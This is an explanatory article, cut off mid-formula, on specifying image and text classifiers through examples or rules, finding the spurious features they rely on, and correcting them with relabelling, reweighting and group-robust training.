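# Specifying a classifier by examples or by rules, and debugging it by editing its rules

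## Specifying a classifier through examples or through rules

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Examples include spam filters, programs that look for eye disease in photographs of the retina, and programs that name the animal in a picture. People can specify a classifier by collecting examples, labelling each with the right class and running a training procedure that finds a rule to fit the labels, or they can write the rule themselves. When the classifier makes mistakes, they can supply better examples or change the rule.

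Computer scientists were already comparing specification by examples with specification by rules in the 1970s, when the rules were short enough to print. Most classifiers now learn from examples, and many are neural networks, whose rules are encoded in millions of numerical weights and can't be read directly. Debugging such a network means finding out which rule it has learned, choosing where to intervene, making the change, and checking what else changed.

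### How training arrives at a rule

Formally, a classifier is a function *f* that takes an input *x* and returns a class *y*. The designer first fixes a set of candidate functions, for instance everything that a network of a certain layout can compute as its weights vary. A loss function then scores each prediction against the true label, and training searches the candidates for one with a low average loss, or risk:

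R(*f*) = E[loss(*f*(X), Y)]

The average is over the distribution that the training examples came from. Developers test the classifier on held-out examples, which come from the same distribution but aren't used in training. They can use the score to estimate how often the classifier will be right on more data of the same kind, but they learn very little from it about how the classifier gets its answers.

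*Simple data mining examples and datasets* (Chakrabarti, 2009) includes a toy data set that lists the outlook, temperature, humidity and wind on 14 days, and whether people played a game on each day. A program might learn the following ordered rules from it: if it is sunny and humid, no play; if it is rainy and windy, no play; if it is overcast, play; if humidity is normal, play; otherwise, play. Applied in that order, the rules classify all 14 days correctly. The order matters because "if humidity is normal, play" gets one of the 14 days wrong when used alone. The four attributes allow 36 combinations, so the rules also classify 22 kinds of day that nobody labelled.

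Unlike the learned rules in this toy case, a neural network's rules are not sentences, but its output still depends on some features of the input and not on others. *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2021) defines prediction rules as "dependencies of predictions on specific input concepts", where a concept is a feature that people can name, such as "wheel" or "snow". If a classifier is more likely to predict "car" when it detects a road, it has a prediction rule about roads, even if nobody wrote or wanted that rule.

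### What people state and what they leave to inference

Implicit specification means choosing training examples and labels and letting a training procedure infer the rule from them. Explicit specification means stating or changing the rule itself. Few methods are purely implicit or explicit, and the main ones differ in what a person has to put into words.

| Method | What a person states | What remains to inference |
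|---|---|---|
| Labels | The class of each training example | Which features decide the class |
| Constraints on training | The labels, plus a condition on the rule, such as "ignore everything outside the animal's outline" | Every part of the rule that the condition does not touch |
| Editable rules | Conditions and the class that follows from each, in readable form | How to weigh rules that conflict or only partly match |
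| Weight edits | That a network should treat one concept like another, for example snowy road like road | Which inputs the network represents as that concept |
| Written policy | In ordinary language, which inputs belong to which class | What the words mean for a particular input |

The rows are not strictly ordered from less explicit to more explicit. A written policy is fully explicit to its human readers, but the language model that applies it has to interpret every phrase, and it learned how to do so from text that the policy's writers did not choose. Labels are fully explicit about the inputs they are attached to, but they don't specify how to classify any other input.

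### Cows, camels and two rules that score the same

Suppose a developer has 100 photographs of cows and 100 of camels. 95 of the cows stand on grass and 5 on sand, while 95 of the camels stand on sand and 5 on grass. One possible rule uses only the background, labeling an image "cow" if it shows grass and "camel" if it shows sand. This rule gets 190 of the 200 images right, or 95%. Another rule uses only the shape of the animal. Shapes are sometimes hard to make out, so suppose this rule mislabels 5% of images whatever the background, which makes it 95% accurate too.

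Now the developer moves the classifier to a place where half the cows and half the camels stand on sand. The background rule's accuracy falls to 50%, no better than chance, while the shape rule's stays at 95%. The gap is larger in worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the subgroup where a classifier does worst. The background rule scores zero because it gets every cow on sand wrong, while the shape rule gets about 95% of them right. Background is a spurious feature here, meaning that it goes with a class in the training data but should not decide how an animal is classified.

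The training labels fit both rules equally well, and nothing in the data indicates that the developer wants a shape rule, so even a good training procedure has no basis for choosing it. The two rules disagree on about 19 of the 200 training images, but each is right on about half of those. Combining the two features does not help either. When background and shape agree, the shared answer is nearly always correct, but when they disagree, the odds are even, so the best possible combination still scores 95%.

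A small change in the shape rule's error rate would break the tie, and which rule the data then favor matters for repair. If the shape rule erred on 6% of images, a training procedure that worked perfectly would choose the background rule, because it would be better by the only measure that training uses, whereas at 4% the same procedure would choose the shape rule.

### Underspecification

The general form of the tie is called underspecification. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified when it could return many different functions with about the same risk on the training distribution. If those functions rely on different rules, which rule the developer gets depends on something other than the data, such as the random initial weights or the order of the training examples.

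They distinguish this from structural failure, in which the spurious feature improves accuracy on the training distribution, so the best-scoring classifier has to use it. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that used surgical ink as a cue. Doctors had drawn ink marks around lesions they already thought cancerous, and their judgment may have relied on information that was not in the photograph. The cow data with a 6% shape error would also be a structural failure. In an underspecified problem, a correction can move the classifier to the right rule without lowering accuracy on the original data. In a structural failure, the correction will lower that accuracy, and a developer who looks only at the held-out score will think the correction made the classifier worse.

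One of their warm-up cases needs no neural network. In a standard model of an epidemic, the number of infected people *I* changes at a rate that depends on a transmission rate β and on the average length of an infection, D. Early on, when nearly everyone is still susceptible, the equation reduces to

d*I*/d*t* ≈ (β − 1/D) × *I*

so the early case counts pin down only the difference β − 1/D. A transmission rate of 0.5 per day with five-day infections gives 0.3, and so does a rate of 0.4 with ten-day infections. Both fit the early data, and they part ways later. In the simulation that D'Amour and colleagues ran, two parameter pairs that fitted the observations identically led to peak infection numbers orders of magnitude apart, and the starting value of the fitting procedure determined which pair came out.

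Their main experiment applied the same idea to image classifiers. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, 50 times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed between runs. On held-out ImageNet images, the networks had an average accuracy of 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A network's rank on the ordinary test barely predicted its rank on the distorted images. Any two networks gave different answers on 16% of ImageNet images and on 51% of images from ObjectNet, a test set of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions.

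The spread depends heavily on the test. The standard deviation was only 0.3 points for images with altered brightness and 0.2 on ObjectNet. ObjectNet accuracy was also just 26%, so some of the disagreement there will be two networks making different mistakes. None of the 50 networks did well on pixelated images, which suggests that retraining with different seeds is not much of a remedy. Even so, the experiment shows that the training data and network design together did not fully determine the networks' behaviour. A much larger model, pre-trained on some 300 million images, narrowed the gap without closing it. Pairs of its fine-tuned versions (fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples) disagreed on 6% of ImageNet images and 25% of ObjectNet images.

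A language experiment in the same paper bears more directly on which rule a classifier has learned. D'Amour and colleagues trained BERT, a language model with 340 million weights, from five different seeds and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to work out which person a pronoun refers to. Accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%, but the classifiers differed in how much they relied on gender stereotypes about occupations. The correlation between a classifier's gender associations and the share of women in each job ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have had no reason to choose one classifier over another.

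*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) trains networks to classify strings of parentheses, a task with exactly two candidate rules. A network may learn either that the parentheses must nest properly or only that there must be equal numbers of opening and closing ones. Like the cow on sand, the test strings separate the two rules. They have equal numbers but do not nest, so a network that learned the nesting rule scores 100% and one that learned the counting rule scores 0%. *A 6 or a 9?* (2025) connects underspecification to what statisticians call the Rashomon effect, the existence of many models whose accuracy is close to that of the best one.

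Choosing a random seed because it tested well has not worked reliably. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) compares the same seeds on two test sets, measuring certified robustness, a proof that small changes to an input cannot change the output. For networks that read handwritten digits, the seeds that did well on one test set also did well on the other. For networks trained on images of frost on Mars, the correlation between the two test sets fell as low as 31%. In medical imaging, *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) argues that because results vary between seeds, researchers need more evidence to claim that one model beats another.

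Written instructions are open to the same problem. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) gave language models programming tasks with incomplete descriptions and sampled ten programs for each. On one benchmark of short tasks, all ten programs behaved alike for between 50% and 73% of the incomplete descriptions, depending on the model. In those cases, the programs all followed one reading of the description, so comparing them would not reveal that other readings existed. The tasks involved code rather than classification, but the result suggests that consistent answers are not proof that a written policy is clear.

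### The soybean comparison

Although examples leave much open, rules learned from them outperformed rules written by hand in the best-known early test. In 1980, Michalski and Chilausky compared two sets of rules for diagnosing soybean diseases. They wrote one set by interviewing a plant pathologist about his reasoning. A learning program called AQ11 produced the other from the pathologist's diagnoses of about 300 diseased plants. Chakrabarti notes that the researchers had picked these plants to be as unlike one another as possible. On the test cases, the learned rules ranked the correct disease first about 97.5% of the time, against 72% for the expert's rules. By Chakrabarti's account, the pathologist "allegedly" adopted the learned rules in place of his own.

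*A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois* (Michalski, Davis and colleagues, 1983) prints both kinds of rules and reports results on 340 cases, which allows a closer look at the gap.

| Result on 340 cases | Expert-written rules | Learned rules |
|---|---|---|
| Correct disease ranked first | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Correct disease first or among the alternatives | 96.9% | 100% |
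| No diagnosis | 2.1% | 0% |

When the expert's rules erred, they usually included the right disease but didn't rank it first. The ranking depended on a numerical score for how well a plant matched each rule, using weights and formulas that the researchers had chosen by experiment. In the expert's rules, important symptoms counted for 80% of the score and merely confirming ones for 20%. Part of the expert's shortfall may therefore come from the scoring rather than from his knowledge of soybeans.

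The learned rules also have oddities. To illustrate their notation, Michalski and colleagues describe purple seed stain as any grower would recognise it, occurring in September or October, with abnormal seeds that have turned purple. The learned rule for the same disease can be satisfied in either of two ways. The first is to meet eight conditions, one of which is purple seeds. The second requires only normal leaves, abnormal seeds and normal seed size, with no condition about purple. The rule worked on the available cases, but the 340 test cases can't show whether it would also work with a seed disease missing from the data, because they cover only the same diseases.

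Ben-David and Mandel (1995), in *Classification Accuracy*, raise the more basic objection that AQ11 "included prior domain knowledge, which was derived from experts". On their reading, the comparison was between expert rules alone and a learner that already had expert help. Bloomfield, in *Capturing Expertise by Rule Induction*, adds that even without such help, people choose the attributes and the training cases, and an expert who cannot explain a decision may be no better at picking examples that would convey it. Bloomfield gave a commercial rule-learning program ten points on a grid, labelled by whether they lay on the line X = Y. The program cut the grid into blocks of yes and no instead of finding the rule "X equals Y".

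In *Some comments on rule induction*, Bratko and Michie replied that experts give good examples more readily than good rules, and cited a 1976 soybean trial in which the expert's rules reached 83% and the learned ones over 99%. On the grid, they replied that no method can find a rule that its vocabulary cannot express, and that writing rules by hand has the same limit. Michie was a director of the firm that sold the program. Both replies are reasonable, but they also concede something to Bloomfield, because whoever supplies the vocabulary has already done part of the specifying.

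Ben-David and Mandel ran their own test without giving the learner expert knowledge. Students graded up to 100 imaginary lecturers on four attributes and then wrote rules to reproduce their own grades. For the 14 who finished, the average squared error on held-out cases was 0.319 for neural networks, 0.533 for a plain regression, and 1.269 for the students' rules. This suggests that people describe their own judgments badly, though the task was simple and the students were not experts. The researchers also tested each student's first draft without any debugging, whereas the builders of working rule systems revise their rules over long periods.

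The gap can disappear when the hand-built system has had that kind of care. Ben-David and Frank, in *Accuracy of Machine Learning Models versus "Hand Crafted" Expert Systems*, compared a working credit-scoring system at an Israeli financial institution with dozens of learned models on 390 loan decisions. The hand-built system chose the correct grade out of ten 43.3% of the time and the best learned model 48.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the researchers treated the grades as numbers to estimate, seven learned models did significantly better than the hand-built system. Overall, these studies found learning from examples more accurate on data like the training data, though not in every case. None of them tested accuracy on data unlike the training data.

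### Why debugging a classifier differs from debugging software

Unlike a modern network, the soybean rules let a person find the faulty part. *Soybean data explanation* (Bloedorn and Edwards, 1992) describes one such repair. The expert's rule for rhizoctonia root rot required below-normal rainfall, yet all ten cases of the disease in the public copy of the data had above-normal rainfall. Edwards reversed only that condition. Reading a second rule showed that it also conflicted with the data over rainfall, but not which of the two was wrong. Edwards tried changing the rule and then changing the data, and the share of cases identified was 50% either way.

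To fix a bug in ordinary software, a programmer reproduces the failure, traces it to the statement that caused it, changes that statement and runs the program again. If a trained network labels a cow on sand "camel", the developer can reproduce the failure every time, but tracing the computation reveals only multiplications and additions, all of them correct. The source code describes the network's layers and training procedure, and it may contain no error. No line of it contains the rule "if sand, then camel", which exists only as the joint effect of a great many weights, most of which also contribute to other answers.

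Changing the program is just as indirect. The usual remedy is to collect images of what went wrong and train further, but Santurkar and colleagues question how well such a correction generalises. Fine-tuning a classifier on cars with wooden wheels does not guarantee that it will recognise scooters and trucks with wooden wheels, which is one reason they looked for a way to edit the weights directly. Retraining from scratch brings back the problem of seeds, since a new run may correct the error on the cow on sand but learn a different unwanted rule. Any correction can also produce collateral errors, which are inputs that the classifier got right before the change and gets wrong after it.

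There is often no written requirement for the faulty behaviour to violate, either. A software test can fail because someone wrote down what the program should do. The developer of the cow classifier wrote down only 200 labels, and a classifier that relies on the background agrees with 190 of them, as many as one that relies on shape. Its held-out score will look fine until the held-out set includes photographs of cows on sand.

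## Finding the rule a classifier has learned

A developer whose cow classifier fails on beach photographs may suspect the rule "if sand, then camel". A rule about bright light or background water would fit the same errors, because beach photographs tend to have all three. To tell these rules apart, the developer groups the errors, guesses which feature each group shares, changes only that feature in a set of inputs, and measures how much the classifier's output changes. The developer also has to check that the edit didn't damage the rest of the picture, since damage alone may change the classifier's answer.

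### From a group of errors to a suspected feature

The background rule and the shape rule are equally accurate on the 200 cow and camel photographs, but they make different errors. The background rule misclassifies only cows on sand and camels on grass, while nearly all of the shape rule's errors are on cows on grass or camels on sand. A table of errors by class and background is therefore enough to distinguish the two rules.

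Such a table can be made only if someone thought to record the background. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) instead groups images automatically, by which regions contribute to a spurious cue and which to the real task. On data sets that included chest X-rays and skin lesions, some small groups accounted for a large share of all test errors. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) looks for likely spurious concepts inside the network by working out how a training step that corrected an error would change its internal concepts. Correcting a missed cow tends to strengthen a spurious concept such as grass, and correcting a false "cow" tends to weaken it. Concepts that really belong to the class show much less of this asymmetry.

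Either way, the developer has learned only that a feature and the errors occur together. Relying on a feature means more than that, and *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) gives an exact definition. Let *h* be the classifier's output, *y* the right answer, and *h̄* the output averaged over the spurious feature while the legitimate features stay fixed. If the spurious feature adds no information about *y* where the classifier is in use, then

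E[(*h* − *y*)²] = E[(*h̄* − *y*)²] + E[(*h* − *h̄*)²]

The last term is the variation in the output that the spurious feature causes, and a classifier relies on the feature if that term is above zero. In the place where half the cows and half the camels stand on sand, let *y* be 1 for a cow and 0 for a camel. The background rule outputs 1 on grass and 0 on sand, so its average output is 0.5 for either animal. Its squared error is 0.5, of which 0.25 comes from relying on the background and 0.25 would remain without that reliance. Removing only the background rule would leave a classifier that outputs 0.5 for every animal, because the original never learned anything about shape.

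### Restyling one concept in a photograph

Santurkar and colleagues built a pipeline that changes a single feature across thousands of photographs, originally to test their method of editing a network's weights. A segmentation network, which outlines objects in pictures, first marks every pixel that belongs to a concept such as grass. A style-transfer program then repaints those pixels with another texture, such as snow, while keeping the image's finer details. The classifier labels the original and altered photographs, and its loss of accuracy on a class shows how much that class depends on the concept. The pipeline needs no new photographs or labels.

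They tried this on VGG16, an image network trained on ImageNet. When they altered the grass, accuracy on "croquet ball" fell by 25%, while accuracy on "collie" did not change. Other classes depended on objects that often appear in the same picture: "groom" depended on a dress, "race car" on a road, and "tench" (a fish) on a person.

The collies are a useful control because they show that repainted grass does not by itself confuse the network. But a croquet ball fills much less of a photograph than a collie does, so repainting the lawn probably changes more of the image, which makes the comparison imperfect. Making plants floral hurt accuracy on "damselfly" 15% more than making them snowy, so each figure measures the effect of one texture swap rather than how much the class depends on plants in general. Somebody still has to judge which concepts are spurious. For their editing tests, Santurkar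 and colleagues excluded by hand the cases where the repainted concept was the object itself, such as the dog in a picture of a poodle.

More fundamentally, the pipeline can test only concepts that a segmentation network can outline, so it would not reveal that a classifier relies on which scanner took an X-ray.

### Writing the suspicion as code

A feature that a text classifier is suspected of using can be as vague as "negative wording". *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) makes each suspected feature precise by having a language model write it as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. Its main test case was natural language inference, in which a classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

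They showed GPT-4o 5,000 training examples in small batches, without labels, and asked for surface patterns that the task does not require. GPT-4o returned 625 patterns. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checked whether the line of code for each pattern matched its description, and repairs and the removal of duplicates left 172. They then used statistical tests to find the patterns that were associated with a particular class both in one part of the data and in a held-out part, and kept the ten with the highest scores for the next stage.

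So far, UNMASK has examined only the data. It next takes examples where a pattern points to the wrong class, such as pairs that contain "never" but are not contradictions, and checks whether the classifier predicts "contradiction" there unusually often. All ten patterns passed this screen. GPT-4o then rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct answer. The line of code confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new pair without seeing the intended label. A pattern counts as confirmed if removing it lowers the classifier's probability for the associated class by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant.

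Ravuru and Srivastava tested two classifiers, one built on BERT and one on RoBERTa, a similar language model with more extensive pre-training. They confirmed nine of the ten patterns on BERT and six on RoBERTa. Five of the ten show the range:

| Pattern | Class it goes with | Odds ratio in the data | Average change in that class's probability after removal | Confirmed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Implies | 3.49 | −15.0 points | Both |
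| The second sentence is over 1.5 times as long as the first | Neither | 3.26 | −11.1 points | Both |
| The second sentence contains a negation word | Contradicts | 2.86 | −7.9 points | Both |
| The sentences contain opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | Contradicts | 8.05 | −10.1 points | BERT only |
| "Always" or "every" in the first, "never" or "no" in the second | Contradicts | 10.01 | −7.4 points | Neither |

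The pattern in the last row had the strongest link to a class in the data, yet neither classifier passed the test for using it. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that a classifier does not necessarily rely on a strong correlation in its data. They are right about the principle, but this row is weak evidence for it. The average fall was almost as large as for negation words, and with only 27 usable pairs, the test would detect an effect of that size at most about a third of the time. The difference between the two classifiers is better evidence. For three patterns that BERT used, the effect on RoBERTa stayed below 3 points with every random seed. Both had the same training data, so studying the data alone could not have revealed this difference.

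The result of such a test depends on the quality of the edits. A human reviewer checked 100 accepted rewrites and found that 94 kept the right label and 98 no longer contained the pattern. In one printed example, about temples in Nepal, the original second sentence uses "neither" and "no one" to deny that the temples may take the pagoda form, and the rewrite uses "cannot" and "unknown" instead. The label is still "contradiction", and the edit removed four patterns at once. "Cannot" is also a negation, but it isn't on the list of words that the code looks for, so this edit tests reliance on the listed words rather than on negation in general. When one edit removes four patterns, the fall in probability is an upper limit on what any one of them contributes.

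Ravuru and Srivastava also ran UNMASK on film reviews, where they expected it to confirm no patterns. Words such as "terrible" and "superb" were strongly associated with negative or positive labels, yet none of the 13 testable patterns passed. The classifier's probabilities moved by less than 1 point on average, presumably because a rewritten review still expressed the same opinion. On online comments labelled toxic or not, all ten patterns passed. Six of them contained words for religions, ethnic groups or sexual orientations, which UNMASK found without any labels for the groups. But the largest effect, a fall of 66.8 points on BERT, came from insults such as "idiot". A toxicity classifier arguably should use these, so people still have to decide whether a classifier should rely on the patterns that UNMASK confirms.

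A full run on the sentence pairs cost under $10 in language model fees. The main limit is that the method can only find shortcuts that a line of code can express, such as word counts and lists of words. It would miss a shortcut based on topic or writing style.

### Attribution maps and the unsuspected feature

Restyling and rewriting both require the developer to suspect a feature first, but attribution maps seem to avoid that need. An attribution map scores each part of an input by its influence on the output, and is usually displayed as a heat map over the image. If the heat map of a cow photograph highlights the sand, the developer has a new feature to test. The simplest maps use the gradient, which is how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the class score. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many copies of the image with random noise added, and integrated gradients adds it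 up along a path from a blank image to the real one. LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs around a single input. Rule summaries of opaque models extend this approach to many inputs.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, tested this by planting a spurious feature. They placed every bird on a sky background and every dog in a bamboo forest, then trained a small network to tell birds from dogs. It correctly classified 97% of pictures that showed only sky or bamboo, so it had certainly learned the background. The maps highlighted the background. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, maps from the 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against a reference map of how the network responded to the background alone.

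The maps helped people less than these scores would suggest. In the same study, 54 participants acted as quality testers and rated dog-breed classifiers from 1 (definitely do not sell) to 5 (definitely sell). The median ratings with the three kinds of map were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound classifier and 2, 2 and 3 for one that used the background. Most participants noticed that the maps for the second classifier highlighted an unexpected part of the image, but some still recommended it. Participants more firmly rejected a classifier trained on wrong labels, with medians of 1, 2 and 1, but they relied mostly on its visibly wrong predictions rather than on the maps.

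In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked what happens when the user doesn't know what to look for. One of their classifiers estimated the age group of a hand from an X-ray. They trained versions of it on images in which one class always carried an added signal, which was a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To confirm that a network relied on the signal, they added it to images the network had put in other classes and counted how often the answer switched to the class that went with the signal. They called a network spurious if more than 85% of its answers switched, and normal if fewer than 10% switched for every signal.

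When the researchers knew about the tag and examined tagged X-rays, the maps from spurious networks matched an ideal map of the tag with a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the method. Maps from normal networks, which did not use the tag, had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61. With dog photographs, the similarity was 0.71 to 0.88 for spurious networks and 0.73 to 0.81 for normal ones, so a highlighted tag was hardly any evidence that the network used it. The maps did not reliably reveal the blur, even to someone looking for it.

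A developer who doesn't suspect the tag may only examine images without one. On those X-rays, maps from spurious and normal networks differed somewhat, with a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the four methods. But the difference doesn't reveal the tag, which isn't in the image, and the developer usually has no normal network to compare with.

Adebayo and colleagues then had 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rate dog-breed classifiers on the same five-point scale. Among people who were not warned about spurious signals, the spurious classifier got a median of 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation and 4 with none. Among those who were warned, only a concept-activation method led to rejection, with a median of 2. This method measures how strongly the output depends on a concept that the user names. It worked because the researchers had put the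 tag on its list of concepts, which amounts to already suspecting the tag.

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) adds the comparison network, one of the things these experiments lacked. The method ranks image regions by their attribution scores over a whole data set, then compares the rankings from the network under test, a network trained on balanced data, and a network trained to predict the suspected attribute, such as a patient's sex. This can locate cues in medical images that people would not notice, but the developer still has to name the attribute and have balanced data for it.

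### Removing patches from vision transformers

Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, measure influence by removing parts of the image. Older methods of this kind cover a region with grey or blur, but a network may react to the grey square itself, a problem known as missingness bias. A vision transformer avoids it because it treats an image as a sequence of square patches, called tokens, and can process the sequence with one missing. For a standard image of 196 tokens, the influence of token *k* is

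Δ*ₖ* = *ŷ* − *ŷ₋ₖ*

where *ŷ* is the network's confidence in the right class and *ŷ₋ₖ* is its confidence without that token. Kang and colleagues then divide the largest influence outside the box that human annotators drew around the object by the largest influence inside it. A ratio above 1 means that the most influential token lies outside the object.

They compared three networks with the same design but different training. On 26,317 images that all three classified correctly, the average ratio was 0.64 for the network trained in the ordinary way with labels, 0.68 for one that had first learned to fill in missing patches, and 0.35 for DINO, which had first learned from unlabelled images by matching the outputs of another copy of itself. So the training method alone can change which parts of an image a network uses. In some photographs, the most influential tokens covered a watermark.

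A high ratio is only a reason to look more closely. "Space bar" had one of the highest, 4.99 in the network trained with labels, but the rest of the keyboard is reasonable evidence for a space bar. Other high ratios came from boxes that annotators had drawn around the wrong thing or from balls that filled a single token. A low ratio may also mislead, because removing one token at a time does not measure the combined effect of several. If grass fills 100 of the 196 tokens, removing one of them may barely change the output even of a classifier that depends entirely on grass. The method is therefore better at detecting reliance on something small, such as a watermark, than on something that fills much of the image, such as a pasture.

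### Features that are present but unused

Another way to look for a rule is to search the network's internal activity for the suspected feature, usually with a linear probe. This is a small classifier trained to predict a feature, such as whether a skin photograph contains a ruler, from the activity in one layer. If the probe succeeds, that layer contains information about the feature, but the network's output may not depend on it.

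Networks often represent features they don't rely on. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) trained small networks on data with one easy and one difficult feature, and could read the easy feature from the networks fairly accurately even when that feature did not predict the label. The 2026 workshop paper *Representation Is Not Reliance* found the same in vision. The visual patterns that make up a shortcut in a network trained on biased data were also present and distinct in a network trained without the bias. Weakening the image regions that carry the shortcut changed what the biased network relied on. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, by Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, found that across 32 language models, the grammatical features a probe could extract did not predict how well a model did on tests of grammar.

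The choice of test images can make this worse. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, trained a skin-cancer network on images with no microscope-lens artifact, so it could not have learned to use one. They then tested it on sets of images in which the artifact was increasingly correlated with melanoma. A linear probe's score for the artifact rose with the correlation, to as much as 12% of the total importance, although the network stayed the same. Their own method, ICON, divides the variation in a layer's activity among all the named concepts and the class label together, and reports how much is left unexplained. It gave the artifact less than 1% throughout. In networks trained on data with the artifact in up to 90% of melanoma images, ICON's score for the artifact in the final output rose to 43%.

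ICON is better than a probe for screening concepts, but it still does not test how changing the input affects the output. In simulations where Rane and colleagues knew the true importance of each concept, ICON's error in two inner layers was 0.34 and 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.52 and 0.39 for the best alternative. That is accurate enough to narrow down the suspected concepts, but the restyling or rewriting test is still needed for the rest.

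*Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) points out that retraining only the last layer of a network can change how much a spurious feature contributes to the output, but cannot make the feature harder to read from the layers below. A developer who checked such a repair by probing those layers would still find the feature, and could wrongly conclude that the repair had failed.

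### What a missed diagnosis looks like

A diagnosis that starts from errors can fail when there are no errors to group. If every cow in the training and held-out images stands on grass, the background rule makes no errors on cows. Paduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* that methods based on errors therefore miss many harmful shortcuts. They instead examine how fine-tuning shifts a classifier's weights and which concepts the weights move towards, which requires no counterexamples. This identifies possible shortcuts, which the developer can then test by creating the missing images of cows on sand.

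A classifier that relies on such a feature loses accuracy when the feature no longer correlates with the class. *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement* (2026) trained language models to judge the sentiment of film reviews, with capitalisation as a planted shortcut. When capitalisation matched the label in 99% of cases, a Llama model's accuracy on clean text was 49.0%, compared with 93.2% without the shortcut. The BERT classifier that Ravuru and Srivastava tested had no planted shortcut. It got 84.6% of ordinary held-out sentence pairs right, but averaged 9.5% on pairs built so that the second sentence reuses the first one's words without following from it. For example, "the lawyer thanked the judge" does not imply "the judge thanked the lawyer".

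A developer can also find a real problem and blame the wrong feature. If a brain-scan classifier relies on sex, and sex is correlated with income among the patients, a probe may give income a high score too. A correction aimed at income would leave the rule about sex in place, and when accuracy did not improve, the developer would not know whether the diagnosis or the correction was wrong.

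## Correcting the behaviour through the data

If the diagnosis is right and the cow classifier treats sand as a sign of camels, the developer can correct this through the training data, without writing a rule about sand. The developer changes the labels, the mix of examples or the weight of each example, and then retrains either the whole network or only its last layer.

### What to change in the data

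Much of the evidence on these choices comes from Waterbirds, a data set with the same structure as the cow problem. For *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto land or water scenes. The classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Each combination of class and background is a group. The training set has 3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water, but only 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land, so the background matches the bird in about 95% of the images. In the test set, half of each kind of bird is on land and half on water.

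Relabelling helps only if the labels are wrong. The cows on sand are already labelled "cow", so the cow developer has nothing to relabel. In Waterbirds, however, three landbird species are labelled as waterbirds, as *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) notes. Looking for such errors first makes sense because several correction methods give extra weight to examples the classifier gets wrong, which often include mislabelled images.

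If the labels are right, the developer can remove examples until the background no longer predicts the class. For the cows and camels, that would leave 5 photographs in each group, or 20 of the original 200. On Waterbirds, it leaves 224 of 4,795 images. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) compiles results in which training on a balanced sample of this kind still gave a worst-group accuracy of 89.1%, compared with 74.9% for ordinary training on all the images. Both networks had already been trained on ImageNet, which is probably why so few images were enough.

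Collecting more of the rare cases avoids throwing data away. When Kirichenko and colleagues generated a version of Waterbirds with no link between bird and background, ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.9%, compared with 73.8% on their version where the background matched the bird in the usual 95% of images. With real photographs, someone has to find the rare cases, such as cows on sand. If there are too few, the developer can create counterfactual examples, for instance by replacing the grass behind a cow with sand and keeping the label.

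### Giving the rare photographs more weight

Reweighting keeps every photograph but changes how much each one counts. In the original 200 photographs, the background rule and the shape rule both score 95%. Suppose each of the 5 cows on sand and 5 camels on grass now has a weight of 19, and every other photograph has a weight of 1. Each of the four groups then has a total weight of 95, for 380 in all. The background rule is right only on the cows on grass and the camels on sand, so its weighted accuracy is 190 out of 380, or 50%. The shape rule is wrong on 5% of each group and stays at 95%, so training now favours it.

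The same weights also correct the structural failure, in which the shape rule errs on 6% of images. The shape rule's weighted error is still 6%, while the other rule's is 50%, so training selects the shape rule. This lowers accuracy on data like the original by one percentage point.

The drawback is that ten photographs now carry half the total weight. If the shape rule misclassifies one blurred cow on sand, that error counts as much as 19 errors on cows on grass. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, warn that a few very large weights can make training unstable, and they add altered images to enlarge the rare groups. Their method also doesn't require labelling each image's background by hand. An expert marks concepts such as "beach" as irrelevant, and the model's scores for those concepts serve as the labels.

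### Minimising the largest group loss

Fixed weights have to be chosen in advance. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or GroupDRO, sets them during training. Let *R*₁(*f*), …, *Rₘ*(*f*) be the average losses of a classifier *f* on each of *m* groups, and *p*₁, …, *pₘ* the groups' shares of the training data. Ordinary training minimises the average loss,

*p*₁*R*₁(*f*) + *p*₂*R*₂(*f*) + … + *pₘRₘ*(*f*)

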